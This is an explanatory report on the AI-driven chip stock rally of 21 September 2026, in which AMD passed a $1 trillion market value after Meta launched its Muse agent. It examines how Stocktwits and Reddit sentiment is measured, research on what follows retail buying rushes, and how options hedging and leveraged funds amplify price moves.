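# Retail enthusiasm and warnings of exuberance in the AI chip rally of September 2026

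## The chip rally of 21 September 2026

On Monday 21 September 2026, shares in three companies that design computer processors made unusually large gains in US trading. Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) rose about 10%, Intel about 12% and Arm Holdings about 17%, and AMD's market value passed $1 trillion for the first time. Thirteen days earlier, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had launched a personal AI agent called Muse. Many investors bought the shares because they expected Muse to need far more server processors than Meta already had.

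A company's market value, or market capitalization, is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, so a 10% rise in the share price raises the company's value by 10%, even if only a small fraction of the shares changed hands that day. Some of the people trading were retail investors, private individuals who trade with their own money. Reports that week described them as extremely bullish, and some commentators took that as a warning sign.

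### The day's moves

AMD closed at a record $615.52, according to *AMD Stock Crosses $1 Trillion In Market Value For The First Time* (Smith, 2026). Arm closed at $322.90. The table compares the three shares with Meta and the main indexes. The index figures and Meta's gain come from the Reuters closing report, published in The Straits Times as *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat* (2026).

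| Share or index | Change on 21 September |
|---|---|
| Arm | +17.16% |
| Intel | +12.14% |
| Meta | +11.4% |
| AMD | +9.95% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (chip companies) | +4.3% |
| Nasdaq Composite (heavy in technology) | +2.26% |
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | +1.49% |

Stories written earlier in the day reported smaller gains for the chip index, which climbed further before the close. *AMD joins $1 trillion club as chipmakers rally on AI-driven demand*, a Reuters report from that morning carried by KSL, put the gain at 2.7%.

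AMD almost certainly finished the day worth slightly more than $1 trillion. In the morning report it had already passed that mark and was trading at $613.31, and it closed at $615.52. *AMD reaches a $1 trillion market cap as chip stocks drive rally* (Ruberry, 2026), written after the close, also put AMD above $1 trillion. At the closing price, a company needs roughly 1.625 billion shares to be worth $1 trillion, so a fall of about one percent the next morning could have put AMD back below the mark.

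AMD became the fourth US chipmaker to pass that market value, after Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron. Nvidia was still worth far more, at over $5 trillion, but investors were paying more for each dollar of AMD's expected profit. KSL put AMD's share price at about 41 times the earnings analysts forecast for the next twelve months, compared with 16.3 times for Nvidia. AMD's multiple was close to its ten-year average of 44.

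AMD's 10% rise to a market value of $1 trillion implies a previous value of about $909 billion, so its shareholders gained about $91 billion on paper. Intel rose 12.14%, from about $575 billion to about $645 billion, a gain of about $70 billion. Together the two companies gained about $161 billion in one session. Each Arm share gained about $47.

The rest of the market also rose, but less evenly. The Nasdaq closed at a record, its first since 2 June, while the S&P 500 ended about 0.4% below its record of 13 August. The Straits Times counted only seven S&P 500 companies at new highs and 29 at new lows. On US exchanges, 16.5 billion shares changed hands, about 2% more than the average of the previous 20 sessions. Falling oil prices and government bond yields helped shares generally that day, and how much of the chip gains to credit to Muse is a separate question.

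### What the three companies sell

A CPU (central processing unit) is the general-purpose processor that runs operating systems, browsers and other ordinary programs. A GPU (graphics processing unit) does the heavy parallel arithmetic that AI models require. Data centers that run AI use both, but for most of the AI boom investors cared mainly about GPUs, which is why Nvidia became so valuable. The September rally was unusual because investors were excited about CPUs.

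AMD sells both CPUs and GPUs. Reuters, in the report that KSL carried, called it Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs and said it had gone from selling single chips to selling complete systems with built-in processors and networking gear. AMD had also been taking CPU business from Intel, helped by growing demand for CPUs that work alongside GPUs in servers for inference (running a trained AI model).

Intel mainly sells CPUs for personal computers and servers. It has large factories of its own, whereas AMD pays other companies to manufacture its chips.

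Unlike AMD and Intel, Arm sold no chips for most of its history. It designed processors, licensed the designs to other companies and collected a royalty on the chips they made. Nearly every smartphone has a processor based on its designs. Arm then moved closer to AMD's and Intel's business by developing a data center chip with Meta. It forecast that this chip alone would bring in $15 billion a year by 2031, according to Sherwood News' *Chip stocks lifted by Arm's barn burner revenue projection hike, Meta deal*. Intel and AMD shares also rose on that announcement. Frank Lee, who covers chip companies for the bank HSBC, argued at the time that AI agents were enlarging the whole market for server CPUs. Investors therefore already knew the basic idea behind the September rally. Muse seemed to add a product that millions of ordinary people might use.

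Muse is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools over many steps, as well as answering questions. Meta gives each user a virtual machine in the cloud, which is a computer defined in software that can share a physical server with many others. Virtual machines run on CPUs, so it was easy to infer that a popular Muse would lead to many CPU orders. On the day of the rally, as Ruberry noted, Muse was the top free download on Apple's app store, and Meta was already a key AMD customer.

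### From the June peak to the September record

The rally came at the end of a violent year for chip shares. By 6 May the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which covers 30 large chip companies, had risen more than 59% since January. In April alone it jumped more than 38%, its best showing since at least October 2000, according to Cyprus Mail's *AMD shares hit all time high as AI infrastructure demand surges* (2026). At its best point in the first half of the year the index had doubled. AMD went up with it, and on 15 June its market value passed $900 billion for the first time, as reported in Stocktwits' *AMD Tops $900B Market Cap For First Time* (2026). (Stocktwits is a social network where investors post about shares.)

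The index reached its record on 22 June and then fell. Through July, investors worried that chip shares had become too expensive and that the technology giants would not keep up their spending on AI data centers, the two main concerns in Reuters' *U.S. chip stocks hit rocky patch* (2026). According to *費半入熊市！19檔科技7月遭血洗跌逾25%* (2026), from the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, the index was 20% below its high on 17 July, the usual definition of a bear market.

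Over July as a whole, the index lost 21%, its worst month since October 2008, during the global financial crisis. According to the Chinese financial news report *半导体“单边牛”崩塌！费城半导体指数单月暴跌21%* (金融界, 2026), the index closed at least 4% up or down on almost half of the month's trading days. Even after rebounding 8.3% over two days at the end of the month, it was 23% below its June record, so it had been down about 29% before the rebound. Every company in the index had fallen since the peak, and more than half had lost at least a quarter of their value.

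Freely available AI models that were cheaper to run and needed less infrastructure were spreading, so some investors wondered whether the industry would need as many chips as it had planned for. Borrowing made the fall worse. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, had to sell billions of dollars of technology shares to meet margin calls, which are lenders' demands for more collateral when a borrower's holdings lose value. Charles Lemonides, chief investment officer of the fund manager Valueworks, told reporters that a fairly strong rebound would not surprise him, but he doubted that chip shares would lead the next stage of the bull market.

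In August AMD forecast quarterly revenue above Wall Street analysts' estimates, but the forecast disappointed investors who had hoped for more. Meta launched Muse on 8 September.

Over the weekend of 12 and 13 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a deliberate global slowdown in AI development on safety grounds. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced support. Choe (2026) reported in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* that AI shares fell around the world on the Monday, with Nvidia losing 3.4% and SoftBank, a Japanese group and major investor in OpenAI, losing 10.7%. The S&P 500 fell only 0.5%. In the same week, the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time in three years. The Nasdaq still finished the week 0.7% higher, according to The Brussels Times' *Nasdaq surges to a new record as AI stocks drive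 Wall Street* (2026).

AMD rose far more than the Nasdaq, which gained 3.6% over the five sessions to 21 September. Smith put AMD's gain at about 25% over the same period and at more than 180% since the start of the year. A 25% gain to $615.52 means the shares started at about $492. That starting point is the close on 14 September, the day of the sell-off, so it may exaggerate the gain somewhat. The price had reached about $560 by Friday 18 September, so more than half of the five-day rise came before Monday 21 September.

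At $560 a share on Friday 18 September, AMD was worth about $909 billion, barely more than in mid-June. On Monday it was worth $91 billion more, a record. The chip index was at its highest in just over a month on the morning of the rally, but still below its June peak.

### The dispute

Two questions were in dispute by then: whether small investors had lost their caution, and whether the demand that buyers were paying for existed. Investors had seen in July how fast these shares could fall, yet by most accounts small investors were more enthusiastic than ever. Some commentators called this exuberance, meaning optimism that lifts prices further than the expected profits can support. *Nasdaq Jumps 599 Points to Hit a New High* (Venema, 2026) credited the surge in all three shares to optimism over Muse, but the news site Implicator pointed out that nobody had measured the processor demand that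 investors attributed to it. How cautious buyers were does not settle whether that demand existed, since reckless buyers might turn out to be right about the processors and careful ones might have relied on a figure that no one had.

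## How retail sentiment is scored and what the scores showed

The main evidence that small investors had lost their caution was the label "extremely bullish" in that week's reports. Bullish traders expect a share's price to rise, and "extremely bullish" is the highest label Stocktwits gives for retail sentiment, a measure of how optimistic small investors sound about a share. The wording suggests a Stocktwits score, but the scores for AMD, Intel and Arm on 21 and 22 September, and the readings from a day earlier, are not readily available. The label is therefore best understood from how Stocktwits produces it and from the earlier occasions when AMD had it.

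### How posts become a label

Every share on Stocktwits has its own stream of short messages, and members can tag a message as bullish or bearish when they post it. Howard Lindzon, a co-founder of Stocktwits, described this feature in *The Stocktwits 'Sentiment' Machine*, published in his newsletter, Howie Town. AltIndex, which sells sentiment data, says in its customer guide, *Mentions & Sentiment*, that the score comes from these tags. Having members choose the tags reduces the need for software to infer what a message means.

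Stocktwits gathers the messages of the last 24 hours and computes three numbers for each share, all on a scale from 0 to 100. Lindzon explained them in Howie Town's *Stocktwits Unique Sentiment Data and NEW Markets Pages*:

- Sentiment runs from extremely bearish at 0 to extremely bullish at 100, depending on which way most of the people posting lean.
- Message volume runs from extremely low to extremely high and measures how much people are posting, whatever their opinion.
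- The participation ratio compares the number of accounts with the number of messages. It reaches 100 when every account has posted exactly once.

If the participation ratio is a simple percentage, 200 accounts that posted a total of 1,000 messages would score 20. A low ratio means that a small group posted much of the content, and Lindzon advised readers to prefer a high one.

Finally, Stocktwits converts the sentiment score into one of five labels: extremely bearish, bearish, neutral, bullish or extremely bullish. Lindzon did not give the cutoffs, but the bands cannot be equally wide. If they were, the top band would start at 80, whereas Gill (2024), in *AMD’s Stock Jumps After Taking Aim at NVIDIA*, reported AMD’s score of 77 as extremely bullish. The top band must therefore cover at least the 23 points from 77 to 100, so two shares with the same label can have quite different scores.

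A score of 77 also doesn't necessarily mean that 77% of the messages were bullish. Lindzon gave no formula, and a score can depend heavily on how a service treats neutral messages. StockTalk, a site for investors in South African stocks, publishes separate percentages for its members' bullish, bearish and neutral posts. In its example, 58% of posts are bullish, 22% bearish and 20% neutral. Leaving out the neutral posts would raise the bullish figure to about 73%. StockTalk also gives the number of posts behind each percentage, so readers can see how large the sample is.

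On Stocktwits, message volume gives some indication of how active small investors are. Bruni (2024), in *Chart Advisor*, a newsletter column about the platform's data, described one meter for this activity and another for how bullish the investors were. He recommended using both to supplement other indicators, much as traders use the number of shares changing hands. A stream can look very bullish when only a few loyal owners are posting, and opinion can be evenly divided when many people are.

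Other companies score similar messages differently. Fidelity, which offers Social Market Analytics' scores to its customers, says the company collects messages from Twitter and Stocktwits, drops those that have little to do with financial markets, scores the rest and adds up the results for each share. Interactive Brokers, another broker that offers the scores, says that recent messages count for more within the 24-hour window and that only messages from accounts certified by Social Market Analytics count. Social Market Analytics also compares the number of messages about a share with that share's normal level, so that a company people always talk about does not appear unusually active every day. Because methods differ, two services could give AMD different scores on the same afternoon without either making a mistake.

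### AMD's earlier readings

AMD had received the top label at least three times in the two years before the rally. Gill reported it in October 2024, the day after AMD presented a new line of AI chips. Shanthi M (2025) reported it again a year later, in *AMD Stock Extends 43% Weekly Surge With After-Hours Gains*, during the surge that followed AMD's deal to supply OpenAI. Malik (2026), in *AMD Crashes CES 2026 With All-Out Offensive Against Nvidia*, reported it in January 2026, when AMD showed more new chips at CES, a technology fair in Las Vegas. The last row of the table shows a much lower reading, from *AMD Worth Nearly As Much As JPMorgan After Stock Breaks $500 Level* (Malik, 2026).

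| Date | Previous label | AMD's label | Message volume | AMD's share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 October 2024 | Bullish | Extremely bullish (77) | Extremely high (81) | Up nearly 3% on the day |
| 8 October 2025 | Extremely bullish | Extremely bullish | Extremely high | Up 11% on the day, 43% in three sessions |
| January 2026 | Neutral | Extremely bullish | High | Up 3.2% since the start of the year |
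| 26 May 2026 | Bearish | Neutral | More than tripled in 30 days | Up 8% on the day, 22% in four sessions |

The "extremely bullish" label evidently doesn't require a mania. AMD received it in October 2024 on a day when its shares rose less than 3% and the bank Citi, which still recommended them, called the company's AI event a "mixed bag". In January 2026, a product presentation moved sentiment from neutral to extremely bullish in a day. A similar reading on 21 or 22 September would show that people posting about AMD were delighted that day, but would not by itself show that small investors had stopped being careful.

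Stocktwits scores do not always follow the share price. The October 2025 reading did fit the price, since AMD had gained 43% in three sessions and its relative strength index, a gauge of recent price momentum, stood at 86. Traders usually treat anything above 70 as overheated. But in May 2026, after AMD had risen 22% in four sessions and closed above $500 for the first time, Stocktwits still rated the mood as neutral, up from bearish. AMD rose by a similar amount, about 25%, in the five sessions to 21 September. So if the September reports did rest on a Stocktwits score, small investors sounded much more optimistic than they had after the comparable rise in May. The score would then add information beyond the price, although it would not show that small investors were wrong.

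These four readings can't show how often AMD gets the top label, because they come from Stocktwits' own news stories, and its writers tend to cover a share when something has happened to it. Even on such days, AMD doesn't always get the top label. *AMD Retail Traders See 'FOMO' Boost For Stock* reports that when AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, presented an upbeat outlook in November 2025, sentiment was only "bullish" and message volume fell back to "normal". Stocktwits' sentiment pages show each share's past readings for up to a year. A count of AMD's "extremely bullish" days over the year to September 2026 would be more informative about the rally than the label alone.

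The user comments quoted in these stories are an even poorer guide to overall sentiment, because a writer can find a delighted owner in almost any busy stream. In the May story, Malik quoted one trader who congratulated fellow owners and another who planned to hold the shares until they reached $1,000. Both sound thrilled, but the overall reading that day was neutral.

### Reddit after the rally

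Reddit, a discussion site with several large forums for small investors, provides a partial check on the Stocktwits label. The financial news site 24/7 Wall St. publishes a list of the shares Reddit users are discussing most, counted at 9:35 a.m., five minutes after US trading opens. Each entry shows the number of comments and upvotes (readers' votes of approval) and labels the mood bullish, bearish or split. The table covers eight of these lists. A dash means the share or fund was outside the top five.

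| Date in 2026 | First on the list | AMD | Nvidia | S&P 500 fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Meta (split) | – | Split | Bullish |
| 23 September | Rivian (bearish) | Split | – | Split |
| 1 October | Micron (bullish) | – | Split | – |
| 7 October | AMD (bullish) | Bullish | Bullish | Split |
| 13 October | Bumble (bullish) | – | – | – |
| 20 October | Meta (bearish) | – | – | Bearish |
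| 22 October | Tesla (split) | – | Bullish | – |
| 5 November | Trump Media (bearish) | Bullish | – | – |

On the morning after AMD's value passed $1 trillion, the company was not among the top five on Reddit, though 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta and Nvidia split Reddit* (2026) noted that talk about its shares was picking up. Meta, whose agent had set off the excitement, drew 408 comments, but commenters disagreed about it. Sentiment was clearly bullish only on a fund that tracks the S&P 500, which 24/7 Wall St. took as a sign of caution about individual companies. A day later AMD was second on the list with 273 comments, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Rivian (RIVN) dominates Reddit chatter with 716 comments and a bearish lean* (2026) classed opinion on it as split.

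That is well below "extremely bullish". The two sites may attract different people, or the same people may behave differently on each. A Stocktwits stream is about one share, so it mostly attracts people who already care about that share, while a Reddit forum brings owners, doubters and bystanders into the same argument. Whatever the reason, the mood on one site can't be taken as the mood of small investors in general.

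Two weeks later, Reddit sentiment was closer to the reports. 24/7 Wall St.'s *AMD and Nvidia dominate Reddit sentiment as AI chip enthusiasm surges* (2026) reported bullish sentiment on both chipmakers, divided opinion on the S&P 500 fund, and quickly worsening sentiment on a fund that tracks the Nasdaq. Traders who favor single chipmakers over the index are less cautious than those who favor the index, because one company's shares are usually much riskier than a basket of hundreds.

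This combination ended within a week, as the talk moved to the dating company Bumble and to Reddit's own shares. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bumble and Reddit top retail sentiment as Nvidia buzz cools* (2026) described a swing away from AI shares altogether. On 20 October traders were bearish on the S&P 500 fund but bullish on a leveraged Nasdaq fund, which multiplies the index's daily gains and losses, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Reddit traders turn bearish on Meta, SPY, bitcoin, and gold* (2026).

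There is very little data on the other two companies in the rally, Intel and Arm. Intel appears once, on 22 October, when 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla dominates Reddit talk with 785 comments, but sentiment is souring* (2026) listed it with a bullish label and 45 comments. Arm, which rose more than AMD or Intel on 21 September, appears in none of the eight top-five lists.

These counts should be treated with caution because some pairs of names have identical figures. Intel and Nvidia each had 45 comments and 190 upvotes on 22 October. The figures also matched for the space companies AST SpaceMobile and Rocket Lab on 22 September, and for bitcoin and a gold fund on 20 October. Most likely, a single discussion mentioned both names and the software counted it twice. If so, Intel's bullish label could easily have come from a conversation that was mostly about Nvidia.

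The commentary published with the numbers is also sometimes wrong. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Micron dominates Reddit trading chatter with 1,071 comments and firmly bullish sentiment* (2026) states that Micron drew more comments than the next four companies combined, but those four have 1,212 comments on the same list, compared with Micron's 1,071.

The number of people commenting is also small. At most 273 people wrote the 273 comments about AMD on 23 September, and the company has more than 1.6 billion shares.

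### What small investors did

Neither Stocktwits nor Reddit records purchases, so enthusiastic posts there don't show how many people bought a share. Ownership data are a little better. By July 2026, before Meta launched Muse, AMD had joined the list of most-owned shares at Robinhood, a brokerage app popular with small investors. Many small investors therefore already owned AMD when its price jumped, and they could be delighted on 21 September without having bought more shares.

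Small investors' net share purchases that week, along with their purchases of call options, would help show whether they were being reckless. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a certain date. It costs much less than the share and can multiply the gain if the price rises, but it can also expire worthless. Heavy buying of calls that expire soon would be much stronger evidence of recklessness than cheerful posts.

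Individual traders sometimes report their trades. On 16 October a member of the Reddit forum r/wallstreetbets announced a $16 million gain on AMD and a leveraged fund of chip shares. He said he had owned AMD since June of the previous year, had now sold everything, and did not plan to bet on rising shares again for a while because economic pressures had cracked the market. 24/7 Wall St.'s *A trader banked $16 million on AMD and SOXL* (2026) reported the post, which had 602 upvotes.

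The trader's post shows how online sentiment can differ from actual trading, though one person with an enormous gain doesn't represent small investors in general. The post mentions AMD, celebrates a huge profit and drew a lot of approval, so a simple count would add it to the excitement about AMD, even though he had just sold.

### Who posts, and what software makes of it

People who post on Stocktwits are not representative of investors in general. In Howie Town's *The Social 'VIX' On Stocktwits*, Lindzon called the platform a place for investors who love stocks and love talking about them all day. Someone who buys an index fund every month and never thinks about it has no reason to be there. This matters for the argument about lost caution because the most cautious small investors are probably the least likely to post.

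Many people who post about a share own it. One of the traders quoted in May had bought AMD at $12.50, so at that day's close of $503.89 his shares were worth about 40 times what he had paid. Shanthi M reported that in October 2025, when AMD traded at about $241, Stocktwits users were already talking about $400 and promising to hold until then. Owners have a reason to hope that others will buy, and after a big rise they have gains to celebrate. People who dislike a share can mostly ignore its stream. Sentiment about a popular share therefore probably leans bullish even on an ordinary day, so a reading is more informative when compared with the same share's past readings than with zero or 50.

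Automated accounts can also distort the scores by posting opinions that no investor holds. The participation ratio detects one account flooding a stream with hundreds of messages, but it would miss a thousand fake accounts that each posted once, which would produce a perfect score of 100. Counting only certified accounts, as Social Market Analytics does, should be a stronger defense, but it also excludes genuine newcomers, who may be the very people a burst of enthusiasm attracts.

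The language of the posts also makes them hard to score. The owner who had bought at $12.50 congratulated "all you bagholders like myself". A bagholder is normally someone stuck with a share that has collapsed, so a program that scores words one by one might well score his message as negative. One popular reply to the $16 million post was a mock prayer from someone who envied the winner. It is hard to say whether that is bullish, bearish or neither, but a program would have to classify it as one of them. Tags avoid much of this difficulty on Stocktwits. Reddit has no such tags, so services that score its comments have to infer the mood from the words. AltIndex, for example, uses language-processing software to do this.

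The last difficulty is timing, because a score that covers 24 hours includes opinions formed before the latest news. A list published at 9:35 a.m. consists almost entirely of comments from before the day's trading. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Reddit's retail crowd goes all-in on AI stocks* (2026) showed AMD as the clear favorite on 5 November, with 186 comments and more than 1,000 upvotes. Eighteen minutes after that count, AMD was down 12.2% and at its lowest price since July, according to a post by the research firm Hedgeye reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *AMD drops 12.2%, falling to its lowest price level since July* (2026).

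## What tends to follow extreme retail enthusiasm

One case, such as AMD's 12.2% drop minutes after an upbeat Reddit count, can't show whether enthusiasm usually comes before a fall. Finance researchers have studied thousands of cases, using brokerage data, posts on investor sites and animated images. Their results conflict, partly because some measured what small investors bought and others measured what those investors wrote. The clearest evidence of later losses comes from sudden rushes to buy shares in small companies.

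### Rushes of buyers on Robinhood

Until August 2020, Robinhood published the number of its customers who owned each stock, and a website called Robintrack recorded the counts about once an hour. In *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns*, Barber, Huang and colleagues (2021) used these records from May 2018 onward to find herding events, meaning days when a stock's number of owners jumped. Each day they took the stocks with at least 100 owners and a rising count, ranked them by percentage increase, and kept the top 0.5%. This gave 4,884 events, about nine a day. The average stock in these events had about 2,500 owners on Robinhood, up 1,100 that day.

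Barber and colleagues then calculated each share's abnormal return, the part of its move that the market's move does not explain. On the day of the rush, the average share rose 14%, mostly at the opening of trading, so many of the new owners bought after the jump. It then lost 3.5% relative to the market over the next five trading days and 4.7% over 20 days, by which point almost two-thirds of the shares had trailed the market. They found little abnormal return beyond 20 days.

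Stronger rushes led to larger losses:

| Size of the rush | Events | Average abnormal return over the next month |
|---|---|---|
| Owners up at least 10% in a day | More than 20,000 | −1.8% |
| Top 0.5% of shares each day | 4,884 | −4.7% |
| Owners up at least 750% in a day | 45 | −19.6% |

A share that jumps 14% often gives back some of the gain, whoever bought it. After allowing for that tendency, Barber and colleagues still found that herding predicted a loss of 2.6% to 2.9% over five days. Buying rushes that came after an overnight price fall were also followed by losses, though smaller ones, which the reversal of an earlier jump can't explain.

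Robinhood's customers as a group lost about 4.3% on each event, even counting those who had bought early, but across all their holdings they did about as well as standard benchmarks. The losses came from joining crowds, and the study does not show that small investors are generally bad at choosing shares.

### Why a price can overshoot

The usual explanation is that a burst of attention brings in many more buyers than sellers. Investors can choose from several thousand shares but have time to consider only a few, and a large price move puts a company among those few. Most people, however, sell only shares they already own. The alternative is short selling, which means borrowing a share, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less, but few small investors do this and Robinhood did not let its customers do it. The extra buyers push the price up, and it tends to slip back once most of those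 interested have bought.

The Robinhood data fit this account. The ten most-bought shares each day made up 35% of net buying on Robinhood, against 24% among small investors generally. Selling was less concentrated than buying in both groups. Robinhood's app also had a "Top Mover" list of the 20 shares with the largest price changes in either direction, which excluded companies worth less than $300 million. Barber and colleagues compared companies just above and just below that limit whose prices had moved by similar amounts. Those above it attracted more buyers. Because the companies were nearly the same size, the list probably brought in the extra buyers.

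Professional traders sharply increased their short selling of the shares that Robinhood customers crowded into, which should have limited the overshoot. But a short seller loses money if the price keeps rising, and the risk is greatest when nobody is sure what the company is worth. *When Price Charts Rhyme* (2026) cites Laarits and Sammon's finding that shares with a large proportion of retail trading are unusually hard to value. More of their value comes from distant profits and intangible assets, and their prices react less to earnings news. AMD's share price, at about 41 times expected earnings, also depended heavily on profits some years away.

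### Optimism and attention in posts

After Robinhood's counts ended, researchers could still collect posts. They have found that the optimism of posts and the number of posts can predict opposite price moves.

In *The Social Signal* (2024), Anthony Cookson, Runjing Lu, William Mullins and Marina Niessner combined data from Stocktwits, Twitter and Seeking Alpha, a site where investors publish articles about companies. For individual shares, optimism and attention both tended to accompany large price moves on the same day. Afterwards, optimism predicted slightly higher returns, while a spike in attention predicted a quick reversal. So an extremely high message volume for AMD on 21 September would have been a worse sign for the share price than an extremely bullish label.

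Optimism stopped predicting the next day's return after the GameStop episode of early 2021, when small investors, many of them on Reddit, drove up the shares of a struggling video game retailer. On Stocktwits, the change came from new users. Posts by existing users were as informative as before, and the effect of attention did not change. An influx of new users can evidently make a sentiment score less useful just when interest in the score is highest.

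The same four researchers got a different result for the market as a whole. In *Market Signals from Social Media*, Cookson, Lu and colleagues (2025) built daily indexes from posts about the 1,500 most-discussed companies between 2013 and 2021, after removing reactions to company news. Days of high optimism typically followed a five-day rise in the market, nearly all of which was reversed over the next 20 days. In an earlier draft, they estimated that when optimism was higher by one standard deviation (a fairly ordinary amount of variation), the S&P 500's return over the next 20 days was 0.37 percentage points lower. One possible reason for the difference is that people who are optimistic about a single company sometimes know something about it, whereas optimism about the whole market is more likely to be a mood.

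In *GIFfluence*, Gu, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2025) tried to measure mood more directly, using the GIFs people attach to their Stocktwits posts. They scored each GIF, such as a rocket heading for the moon, by how often it appeared in posts tagged bullish versus bearish. From September 2020 to 2024, a one-standard-deviation rise in this score was associated with a 0.27% higher return on the S&P 500 that day and a return about 1.3% lower over the following month. The later shortfall is larger than the same-day gain, probably because a cheerful day often comes after prices have already risen too far. Four years is a short period for this kind of test, though Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern within two days when they measured mood every half hour.

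They also tested bullish and bearish tags from posts without animations and found no comparable reversal. This matters for the September reports because Stocktwits' labels reportedly come from those tags. The tags tended to follow earnings news, so a day of bullish tags may partly reflect good results and may not be cause for alarm.

*Unleashing Expert Opinion from Social Media for Stock Prediction* (2025), however, reports that overall sentiment in Stocktwits posts from 2017 to 2023 predicted price movements no better than random guessing, possibly because it combines different kinds of optimism. *Wisdom or Whims* used language models to sort 96 million Stocktwits messages from 2010 to 2023, and found that optimism based on price charts predicted lower returns while optimism based on a company's business predicted higher ones. An "extremely bullish" label covers both kinds, so it doesn't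 distinguish a post celebrating AMD's break above $600 from one arguing that Muse would need more CPUs, which is an argument about the business even if it turns out to be wrong.

### The case for small investors

Other research takes a more favorable view of small investors. Eric Kelley and Paul Tetlock studied $2.6 trillion of retail trades from 2003 to 2007, about a third of all self-directed retail trading in the United States at the time, according to Columbia Business School. Shares that small investors bought more than they sold earned higher returns afterward for at least one month and up to three.

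Such a result has two main explanations. Small investors may have information that prices do not yet reflect, perhaps from their jobs or from using a company's products. Or they may supply liquidity, meaning they are willing to trade when others are in a hurry. If a fund has to sell quickly, the price dips, and whoever buys from it profits when the price recovers.

The evidence on liquidity is mixed. Barber and colleagues cite one study in which the pandemic retail boom generally made shares cheaper to trade, and another in which volatility fell and liquidity improved when Robinhood's system went down and its customers couldn't trade.

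Barber, Lin and Odean (2023), in *Resolving a Paradox*, explain how small investors can lose money even though their purchases predict gains. Tests like Kelley and Tetlock's give every share equal weight, but small investors put much of their money into a few shares that attract wide attention. Barber, Lin and Odean tested a strategy of buying the shares that small investors were buying most heavily and betting against those they were selling most heavily. It lost 14.8% a year among shares with heavy retail trading and gained 6.6% a year among the rest, so small investors seem to trade better in shares that attract less attention.

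Small investors also don't always chase rising prices. Luo, Ravina and colleagues (2025), in *Retail Investors’ Contrarian Behavior Around News, Attention, and the Momentum Effect*, used a large set of US brokerage accounts and found that small investors tend to sell after big positive earnings surprises and buy after big negative ones. The price therefore adjusts more slowly and keeps drifting in the direction of the news.

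Recent experience with AI shares also favors the optimists. Sherwood News reported that, according to JPMorgan's analysts, small investors had leaned toward large AI companies since 2023 and had sold other S&P 500 shares to invest in them. Its headline credited these investors with being on the right side of the trade for years. Anyone who had sold because of their enthusiasm would have missed much of the AI boom.

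### Call options and leveraged funds

Borrowed exposure can enlarge a price move because it makes dealers and fund managers buy after a rise, whatever they think of the company.

When a small investor buys a call option, the seller is usually a dealer that doesn't want to bet on the share price. The dealer would lose money if the price rose, so it buys some of the shares as a hedge. The number it needs depends on how likely the option is to pay off. Suppose a dealer has sold calls on a million AMD shares and initially needs to own 300,000. If the price rises and it now needs 500,000, it has to buy 200,000 more, which would cost about $123 million at AMD's closing price on 21 September. Those purchases can raise the price again and require more hedging. When the price falls, the dealer sells shares, and when the options expire it no longer needs the hedge.

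This feedback arises only if dealers have sold more options than they have bought. Many investors sell calls on shares they own to earn income, and a dealer who buys those calls hedges the other way, selling shares as they rise and buying them as they fall, which steadies the price. Heavy call buying by small investors is therefore not enough to predict the effect, which depends on dealers' overall position.

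Leveraged funds work more predictably. The best-known one for chip shares, Direxion's SOXL, aims for three times the daily move of a chip index. It therefore needs $300 of exposure for every $100 of investors' money, and it has to restore that ratio every day.

Suppose the index gains 10% one day and loses 10% the next:

| | Index | Triple fund | Exposure before rebalancing | Exposure needed | Trade |
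|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | $100 | – | $300 | – |
| After +10% | 110 | $130 | $330 | $390 | Buys $60 |
| After −10% | 99 | $91 | $351 | $273 | Sells $78 |

The index is down 1% and the fund is down 9%. The fund lost much more than three times as much as the index because it bought exposure after the rise and sold after the fall.

The fund loses value when prices go back and forth. If the index alternates between gains and losses of 4% for 20 days, it ends down about 1.6%, while the fund loses about 13.5%. In July 2026, chip shares moved by at least 4% on almost half of all trading days. If the index gains 10% two days in a row, it is up 21% and the fund is up 69%, more than three times as much. The Reddit trader with the $16 million gain had used SOXL only for a short bounce, according to 24/7 Wall St.

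A fund with assets A that aims for L times a daily return r has to trade L × (L − 1) × r × A each day. For a triple fund, that is six times the return times the assets. If its index gained 4.3%, as the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index did on 21 September, the fund would have to buy exposure worth about 26% of its assets. A fund that aimed for twice AMD's daily move would have had to buy AMD exposure worth about 20% of its assets that day. Investors who cash out of a fund after a good day reduce these amounts.

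Funds usually make these trades near the close. On the day of the rally, the Philadelphia index climbed further before the close. Heavy rebalancing might have caused this, but ordinary buyers could have caused it just as easily.

These funds have become much more important since the Robinhood research. AMRO, an economic research organization for East and Southeast Asia, estimates that US leveraged funds rebalance about $50 billion a day, roughly four times as much as in early 2026. It is particularly concerned about funds tied to a single company because all their trades are in one stock, whereas an index fund spreads its trades over many.

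Small investors are a large part of this growth. *Leveraged ETFs ride retail trading boom as single-stock bets redefine market stress* (InvestmentNews, 2026) describes research by Direxion and the data company Vanda, which found that small investors had turned leveraged funds from a niche tool into a central part of active trading. Direxion sells such funds, so it has an interest in presenting them as normal. *The Hottest ETFs of 2026 Come With a Dangerous Warning Label* (Stalter, 2026) reported that some single-stock funds had gained more than 500% for the year by July, but a collapse in South Korea had already hurt the small investors who bought them there.

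### A company as large as AMD

Barber and colleagues found no discernible pattern after herding in companies worth more than $1 billion, and AMD was worth about $1 trillion on 21 September. If small investors bought $500 million more of a $1 billion company's stock than they sold, they would acquire half the company, and the price would surely jump. The same purchase would be 0.05% of AMD.

Their method was also unlikely to pick out a company like AMD, because it ranked shares by the percentage increase in owners, and a popular share can gain many new owners without coming near the top of that ranking. Apple had 645,535 owners on Robinhood on one afternoon in August 2020, so even a 10% increase would have taken about 65,000 new owners in a day.

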